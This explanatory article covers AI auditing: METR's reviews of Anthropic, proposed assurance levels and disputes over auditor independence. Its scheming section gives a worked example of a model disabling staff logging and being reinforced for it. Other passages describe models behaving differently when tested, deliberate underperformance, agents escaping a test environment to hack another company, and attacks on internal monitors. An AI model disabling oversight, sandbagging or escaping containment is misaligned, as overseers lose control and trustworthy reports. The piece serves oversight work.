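# How Well AI Auditors Can Evaluate Large, Complex AI Systems

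## What an AI audit is and why large systems are hard to audit

An AI audit is a structured examination that checks an AI system, or the company that built it, against stated claims or standards and reports a conclusion. The practice borrows from accounting, where outsiders have checked companies' books for investors since the nineteenth century, and from safety inspections of workplaces, food and aircraft. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) considers it essential to have a baseline before the audit starts. The baseline may be a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy, and an examiner without one can describe a system but cannot judge whether it passes.

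Evaluations and red-team exercises are often called audits. An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as how often it writes working attack code. An auditor can use the results as evidence, much as an accountant uses a stock count. In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to make the system do something its developer forbids. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is little evidence that the system is secure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that in penetration testing, the equivalent exercise for computer networks, a real attacker with the resources of a state may succeed where the simulated one failed.

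Certification is a formal decision that a product meets a standard, often as a condition of selling it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that member states designate as "notified bodies" assess some high-risk systems before they reach the market. An audit can support certification, but it can also end in a list of objections.

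### Origins

Since the 1950s, social scientists have run "audit studies", field experiments that present people with cases that differ in only one trait. In a 2004 study that Mökander describes, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. In the 2010s, researchers applied the method to online platforms, using scripted visitors to look for unequal treatment in advertising and search results. Audits of software that classifies or selects people followed. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru showed that face-classification systems identified gender much more accurately for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. In 2021, New York City passed a law that bars employers from using AI in hiring decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it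 for bias within the past year.

Each of those systems did one job, so an auditor could say beforehand what a wrong result would look like. With general-purpose models, auditors could no longer do this. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, and small private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, began testing frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that frontier AI auditing still did not exist by their demanding definition, which requires deep access to non-public information. Later that year, the leading developers promised outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered these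 agreements short of the promise.

### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the developer and can see a great deal, but companies rarely share the auditors' findings with outsiders, as Verma and colleagues note. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid slowing them down. Contracted auditors are outside specialists whom the developer hires for a defined task, as when a security firm probes its network. Third-party auditors are independent of both the developer and the system's customers.

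The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes minimum conditions for an auditor's independence. The developer should not own or govern the auditor, have other significant business with it, or make any payment to it that depends on the findings. The auditor should also keep full editorial control. Some of the best outside work of 2026 does not meet this last condition, including the example that follows.

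### One audit from start to finish

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) documents an audit unusually well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development in any field. METR assessed that claim and left aside the risk report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

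Anthropic then gave a small METR team a non-public supplement on 6 March 2026, under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could also ask Anthropic's employees questions in a shared chat channel.

The survey was the main evidence because Claude had scored so high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they no longer put an upper limit on its ability. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%". Five initially chose another answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned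 from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. For comparison, METR had its own measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete.

METR assessed five claims, asking whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR graded the reasoning for three of the five as having a "significant issue". None received "critical issue", the grade for a fault severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. One objection was that an answer of "under 50%" fits any probability from zero to a half, so it cannot support "very low". Another was that the survey asked only about replacing researchers, although AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

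METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and final versions on 27 April, and published its review on 8 May (METR, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR recommended a larger follow-up survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "under 1%". It also wrote a second version of the review that accounted for the correction it expected Anthropic to make to the survey result.

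METR's agreement relied on two kinds of evidence from after the model's release, METR's own test results and the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any field. METR (2026) also relied on post-release evidence in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developer. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents. An auditor who has to decide before release whether a model is safe doesn't have this evidence.

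### A large AI system as an auditor meets it

An AI system is built around a trained model, a very large set of numbers called weights that training has adjusted until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A company holds many checkpoints, alongside research models, preview builds for partners and versions adapted to single customers.

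Every deployed copy of a model runs inside other software. The developer places a system prompt before the conversation to give the model standing instructions. Connected tools let the model search the web, run code or read files. Filters screen inputs and outputs, monitors look for misuse, and a router may select which of several models answers a given request. Developers can change any of these without changing the model's weights, and they often do, so two people using the same product on the same day may in effect be using different systems.

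Some of the most consequential uses of AI models are inside the companies that develop them, sometimes with wider permissions than the public product and sometimes long before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and described how they monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would withstand serious efforts to stop them. Testing the public products could not have settled that question, because the answer depended on internal safeguards. Outsiders can also miss configuration mistakes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a lapse that Anthropic itself disclosed and that an outsider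 testing the public service would have been unlikely to find.

### Four sources of difficulty

**Auditors cannot test every possible input.** A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10<sup>100</sup> different twenty-fragment messages, and real sessions run to many thousands of fragments, so auditors have to sample. If *n* randomly chosen trials produce no failure, the true failure rate may still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. After a million trials without a failure, the rate could still be about three per million, or 3,000 failures a day on a service with a billion daily conversations.

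Even that bound assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers do not pick their inputs at random, and a model may behave differently under test if it can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. METR's main disagreement in the sabotage review was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a related experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which kept the tasks fixed and varied only the user's identity. The average effect was small, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI labs, who are the sort of people likely to be testing them.

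In ordinary software, an auditor can often find the line of code that produced a decision. A model has no such line, because whatever rule it follows is spread across the enormous quantity of numbers that make up its weights. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and auditors use this as partial but unreliable evidence of how the model reached its answer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, and that this is no longer visible in newer models. Auditors cannot rely on documentation to fill the gap either. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting training data as slow and optional.

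Some of an AI system's behaviour arises from several components together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry out the same job when other software feeds it the steps one at a time. Good filters and monitors can also keep a worrying model fairly safe. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one part soundly and then wrongly drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find a product's filters excellent, but a thief who copies the model's weights can run it without them.

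**The system can change during the audit.** A developer may connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to another model while the auditor is still working. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research claim took 52 days from first documents to final text. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the claim nor METR's verdict covered.

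### What the auditor can see

How much these difficulties matter in a given audit depends partly on access, for which the field uses three terms from software testing.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Ordinary customers have roughly this level of access, and Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators do too.

Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's written reasoning, the probabilities it assigned to alternative words, or part of its internal activity. An auditor can sometimes use this information to discover that a model reached an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way.

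White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights, its design and all of its internal activity as it runs. The auditor can then study the computation directly, but the developer has to trust someone else with its most valuable property.

None of the three categories covers company records, training data or conversations with staff. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends getting access to these through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily within a developer with some of its employees' access.

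### Three views of what auditors can achieve

Brundage and colleagues are hopeful that independent auditors can judge even the largest systems once they have deep access and agreed standards. Sceptics argue that auditors who rely on developers for access, income or permission to publish are too weak to act as a check on them. Others conclude from the quantity of evidence that only AI models can examine systems of this size. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that when METR investigated a 2026 hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, it faced about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI use to analyse the evidence.

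The disagreement comes down to six questions:

- Do auditors have tools that measure what they need to know?
- Are there enough auditors with the right skills, and do they have enough time?
- How much access do they need, and how much do developers give them?
- When experimenters plant a fault in a model, do audit methods find it?
- Can an audit keep pace with a system that changes every few weeks?
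- Who checks the auditors' work, and who acts on what they report?

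## The view that outside auditors can do the job with access and standards

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. The 48 authors come from universities, policy institutes and groups that test frontier models, and some of them, including those at METR and Apollo Research, would presumably gain work from the auditing they recommend. They start from other industries, where outsiders routinely examine secret and complicated things and publish conclusions that strangers rely on. They think AI auditors can't yet do the same, mainly because developers show them too little and the field has few agreed standards, but they consider both problems fixable.

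Many people outside the auditing groups agree at least on access. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the 2018 study of face classification. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also values outside assessment as a complement to companies' internal safety work, not a replacement for it.

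### Why published information is not enough

Developers publish long reports about their new models, but a reader usually can't tell from them exactly how the developer ran a test, whether the result would hold under other conditions, or whether anyone softened or dropped a bad finding. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon would be useful to that person. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to read the confidential material and publish a conclusion about it, instead of asking developers to publish everything.

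They also expect public information to become less useful. A developer may keep its most dangerous systems for its own staff or selected customers. When several models work together on a problem, the final answer reveals little about how they reached it or how they might go wrong. A more capable model could also deliberately do badly on a test, and an outsider who sees only the score would mistake this for a lack of ability.

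A developer's own safety staff may face pressure to narrow their checks or approve a model early, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts.

There is some evidence that outsiders catch what insiders miss. Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States, which found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. In March 2026, according to GovAI, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that access helps auditors find faults, but weaker evidence that they can vouch for a system's safety, because an auditor who finds several vulnerabilities still doesn't know how many are left.

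### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues would focus audits mainly on the company rather than the model, to avoid abstraction errors. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but never learn of an internal tool with wider permissions. Another might test a trial configuration that differs from the one customers use. An auditor who checks only the public product can also miss a serious weakness elsewhere in the company. Thieves have already stolen research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

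Under this proposal, a lead auditor would combine evidence about models and systems with evidence about computing hardware and governance. Hardware records matter because an unexplained block of computing time could be an undisclosed training run, or a sign that the company doesn't know what its machines are doing. Governance evidence covers who makes decisions, who is accountable for them and how staff behave under pressure. It also helps the auditor decide how far to trust a document, since its writers may have had reasons to make things look good.

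Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the same conclusion by citing the hack that OpenAI's agents carried out and METR later investigated. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

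Organisation-wide scope is one of eight design principles in the proposal. The others are:

- coverage of four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and harms that grow out of people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence;
- a stated level of assurance;
- deep but secure access;
- monitoring that continues after the main audit;
- expert auditors who are financially independent;
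- rigorous methods, with auditors free to choose their own measures instead of checking the company's;
- reports in a standard form that set out scope, reasoning and confidence.

The authors compared their four risk categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every entry except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. The authors deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, so a company could pass an audit at any level while contributing to those changes.

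### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how much they can rely on an opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
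| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At **AAL-1**, auditors send inputs to several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and can switch safety filters on and off. They also receive a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They largely accept the company's statements, such as its account of how it trained the model, without checking them. They can notice that a model writes working attack code in standard tests, or that a stated policy has no supporting documents. They are likely to miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing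 produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

At **AAL-2**, auditors gain grey-box access, samples of training logs, part of the training data and records of past incidents, and they interview staff across several departments. They rerun some of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They can conclude, for example, that the company's test results are reproducible and that it followed its own release procedure. This is enough to expose sloppiness or selective reporting of favourable results. The auditors still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run.

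At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model and authority to examine any system or decision. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and the audited company no longer pays them directly. They could conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. That conclusion depends on their monitoring equipment working and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent. The paper acknowledges that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on this level when the stakes are very high.

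At **AAL-4**, the top level, auditors plan for a company that tries to evade the checks, and their conclusions would hold even if it did. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers make unannounced inspections, keep logs that reveal tampering and take sample chips apart to look for hidden changes. The approach is modeled on arms control and could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The auditors assume only that nobody has invented a wholly new method of evasion or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

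The authors call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's pre-2026 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that some other industries would not call work at this level an audit.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology that doesn't yet work at the scale of a frontier company. Auditors would need to account for a developer's computing power closely enough to rule out a secret training run, which the paper describes as technically hard. They would also need secure ways to examine valuable models. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try out software that protects both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in production. Somebody would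 also have to coordinate many specialist teams for years and find funding that doesn't come from the developer.

The cost estimates may be low for difficult cases. METR's spending on AI use alone in its investigation of the OpenAI hack falls within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. A more serious limitation is that both of the levels judged achievable by mid-2026 assume the company is honest. Outside auditors might one day catch a developer that sets out to deceive them, but how to do so is still being researched.

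### Testing a stated claim

An auditor with full access still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research proposes that the developer state a specific safety claim and that the evaluator try to verify or falsify it. OpenAI likewise thinks a useful evaluation report specifies the claim the test was meant to support. METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated research shows the benefit, since METR could assess the staff survey against a definite claim.

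Apollo applies the method to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

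1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to while the company was using it internally.
4. If it reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect this.

The claim about training can be false even if the developer never intended to reward subversion. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Common versions of the method use each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average score for that task. For example, a model might make ten attempts at a programming job. Nine are honest and score 0.4 each. In the other, the model switches off the logging that lets staff watch it, finishes without interruption and scores 1.0.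 The average is 0.46, so the subversive attempt has an advantage of 0.54 and training reinforces it, which makes the claim false for that task.

To look for such cases, an evaluator needs records of the kind that Apollo Research lists for what it calls a training-run assessment:

- the tasks and environments in which the model trained;
- the reward signals;
- transcripts of the model's attempts;
- the examples used for fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen answers;
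- checkpoints from different stages of training;
- an account of how the developer responded to warning signs.

The auditor and the developer have to agree on what counts as subversion before the auditor examines anything. Otherwise the developer could dismiss an awkward finding by narrowing the definition afterwards, especially in a borderline case such as cheating on a programming test. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, distinguishes things that researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities that they have to infer. Subversion is closer to an abstract quality, so the auditor also has to show that the signs it chose to look for indicate subversion.

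The evaluator can then search the transcripts for subversive attempts and calculate their advantage. Reading a sample is not enough, because if a training run contains 50 million attempts and a random sample of 10,000 shows no subversion, the whole run could still contain about 15,000 subversive attempts by the rule of three from the previous section. It also helps to write subversive attempts by hand and submit them to the graders, since a high score reveals a faulty incentive even if the model never discovered it. With enough computing power, the evaluator could also repeat part of the training without the suspect tasks and compare the resulting models.

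With checkpoints, auditors can see whether a model's tendencies change during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI took checkpoints from different points in a reinforcement-learning run and fine-tuned each on invented documents. These described what the model's grader liked and what another authority, such as the user or the law, liked. The researchers then tracked whose preferences the model followed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that, as training goes on, models can come to favour the grader over users' instructions or over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders.

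When vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been different, or the method may be sensitive to details, and one replication from a training course can't settle which. Even a clear positive result would be indirect evidence. A tendency to please its grader might lead a model to tamper with the grading, but that tendency doesn't prove that training ever rewarded tampering.

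The evaluator should also ask what staff did when they noticed a problem. If they corrected the faulty reward, the record supports the developer. If they only penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, they may have taught it to stop writing them down, which would also weaken the claim about detection.

A claim that passes all these checks is better supported, though not proved. A model could also learn to subvert from something other than reward, such as text from early in its training, which is one reason Apollo wants all four claims examined. A weakness of the approach is that a developer may state only the claims it expects to pass. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by letting auditors set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

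Apollo is now trying out the method. Under an agreement announced in November 2026, six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining the four claims, with restrictions on what they can see. The pilot is fairly close to AAL-2 in length and depth, but it covers one kind of risk rather than the whole company.

### What carries over from other industries

Financial audit provides the clearest evidence that outsiders can handle a company's secrets. Accountants read confidential records under professional duties of secrecy, and companies planning a merger show sensitive files to "clean teams" who take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. These arrangements could work for AI, as could financial auditors' practices of separating error from fraud and drawing an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without good reason.

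AI auditing has no equivalent of the accounting rules. Two accountants who disagree about when a sale becomes revenue can consult a detailed standard. METR and Anthropic had no such standard for how much evidence supports "very low" risk. Auditors can use company policies, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and state laws, but these differ even in the risks they cover. According to Brundage and colleagues, the main California and New York laws omit harms from people's interaction with AI. GovAI notes that Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with its law. This requirement creates demand for audits but does not set a common measure of safety.

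Settled rules haven't made financial audits reliable, as the failures at Enron and Wirecard show. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors shouldn't earn most of their income from a few large clients, which will be difficult when there are only a few frontier developers. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. AI auditors will probably face the same misunderstanding, and assurance levels are partly meant to prevent it.

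Private laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories show that companies will voluntarily pay for product certification if customers avoid products without it. A laboratory can test a few toasters and draw conclusions about the whole production line. AI is easier in one respect, because two copies of a model's weights are identical. But the developer may change the software around them every week, so the product on sale may soon differ from the one that was certified. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as an example of what can happen when regulators let a manufacturer do too much of its own certification.

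Bank supervision copes better with change. A bank's loans and deposits also change daily, so examiners work on site and come back. GovAI cites banking, nuclear power and meat production as precedents for placing evaluators inside AI companies, and recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. But bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank without its managers' consent, while METR and Apollo got into Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' permission.

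## The view that the auditing trade is too weak and dependent to be a check

Critics of the auditing trade base much of their case on the fact that a company can revoke the access it gives an auditor. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave METR as an example of such an evaluator and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Four days later, Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent, has far too few staff, and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't withdraw.

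In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on audits in fields such as finance, pollution control and food safety. They discuss ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and which some enthusiasts had recommended as a model for AI. The ratings cover everything from global warming to executive pay, often under standards so loose that a company can do well without changing much. Raji and colleagues warn that such certificates can become "cheap talk", and that AI audits could too. They argue that if a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor may see and can ignore the result, the audit may in practice be no different from the company checking itself.

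### The company chooses, pays and admits the auditor

Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to pick a lenient one. They are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that gave their car an unfavourable report, so strict stations lose business even when no one offers a bribe. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits.

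The best evidence in the review on how payment affects auditors is a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors. They reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool distributed by the government instead of by the firm they were auditing. The payment arrangement was assigned at random, so the result can't be explained by honest firms choosing honest auditors. But pollution is easier to remeasure than a model's "very low" risk, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch.

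Some early AI audits had the same weaknesses. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation for only one of its assessments and included no independent tests of its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and required readers of the results to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped its auditors frame the questions.

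METR looks different because it takes no money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning model use that developers normally sell, and Gyges values these at millions of dollars. An evaluator has to run the model, so free use for that purpose is closer to access than to payment. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, so if a developer cut them off, that work would suffer as well as the audit.

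Gyges also traces money that reached METR indirectly. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation that METR split off from. It later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. METR bans gifts from developers' employees, but that ban alone would not exclude money from the developers' investors.

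Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund. They also suggest an oversight board like the one Congress created for financial auditors in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. The board could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. A central fund alone would not change METR's position much, because Anthropic already pays METR no fee and can still decide whether to invite it back.

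### Social ties soften judgement

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedded auditors to grow fond of the people they examine. He told Krywko that these auditors get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Friday nights. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She means that auditors may come to see things as the company does, even if nobody bribes or threatens them.

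Research on other trades supports the worry. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams made less accurate assessments when they dealt directly with clients.

METR had ties to the industry before any of its staff had a desk at Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

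METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also sets out a conflict-of-interest policy. Disclosure helps, but a reader who learns that an auditor has friends at the company still can't tell how much to discount the findings. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether the problem is as bad as Gyges thinks.

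A cooling-off period would stop people from auditing a company they had recently left, or from taking a job at one they had just audited, but it wouldn't address friendships or a shared office. Regular rotation of auditors limits familiarity, but the evidence for it is mixed. One study found that companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a new audit partner took over, which suggests that new partners catch errors their predecessors missed. However, a new auditor has to learn the company from scratch.

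That drawback could be serious in AI. Chiodo says that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. This is in tension with his warning about Friday drinks, because the employees who can explain the systems are the ones an auditor is likely to befriend.

### The company can redact

Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but said the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that opens with such a reservation has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to depend on politics and commerce.

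This was tested within two months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

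According to METR, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to give it the full report. White (2026), writing for the company, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off.

Still, METR does publish criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had found the evidence in an earlier report inadequate. A thoroughly captured auditor would not have published either criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the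 risk was low, so they don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

The terms also vary between engagements. METR had more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report* than in earlier outside evaluations. Later in the year, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved the final text.

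Auditors can provide a partial safeguard by judging the redactions in public. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) assessed how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the omissions were material. This gives readers a second opinion, though they still have to trust METR.

### The auditor has no power to compel

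Gyges contrasts METR with bank regulators, whose work can lead to prison for bankers who break the law. He would have preferred a legal agreement that gave an auditor enforceable powers as well as the right to publish.

Without such powers, auditors depend on what the company chooses to show them. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Raji and colleagues describe a study of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, in which the auditors missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

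An embedded auditor is harder to manage in this way. A study of 205 English hospitals found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspection periods, but a company can't easily prepare for an auditor who is there every day. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR had employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems by October 2026. Such access answers part of the complaint about evidence, but Anthropic still controls it.

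METR has some leverage, because a company that has publicly praised an auditor would look bad if it then removed it. That leverage is weaker if competitors have no auditor and face no consequences for it. Amodei has asked governments to require the same access at other frontier companies, and such a law would answer much of this objection.

### Why a favourable report may show little

Suppose that half of all systems are safe and that auditors pass 95% of the safe ones. If a strict auditor passes 20% of the unsafe systems, a system that passes has about an 83% chance of being safe. If a lenient auditor passes 80% of the unsafe ones, that chance is about 54%, barely above the 50% before the audit. These figures are invented, but in practice the public sees the same favourable report in both cases and usually doesn't know which kind of auditor wrote it.

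Companies can also use an audit to make a product look better checked than it is, a practice known as audit-washing. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's test method. The claim had no bearing on the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected its photographs. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It mentions New York City's rule on hiring audits as apparently too narrow to change much.

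Gyges goes further and says that Amodei's proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence of social ties and weak powers doesn't establish that motive, and Amodei's request for a legal requirement counts against it.

### Independence and ability are different problems

Gyges thinks METR would be too small to check Anthropic even if it were fully independent. This charge is separate from the one about independence, so evidence about friendships or funding doesn't support it. METR's staff found a flaw in Anthropic's survey and several vulnerabilities in its monitoring, so they can do at least some of the work. This doesn't prove they are independent, since a capable auditor can find a fault and still describe it too gently.

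An independent auditor can also fail to test for the right thing. NIST, the US standards agency, is a public body that regularly tested face recognition, yet for years it failed to measure differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after Buolamwini and Gebru published their 2018 study. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

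In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra says companies rarely make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to test, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. If that is right, a publicly funded auditor with no ties to the industry would have the same problem, though better methods wouldn't stop an auditor from going easy on a company.

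### The case for public inspection

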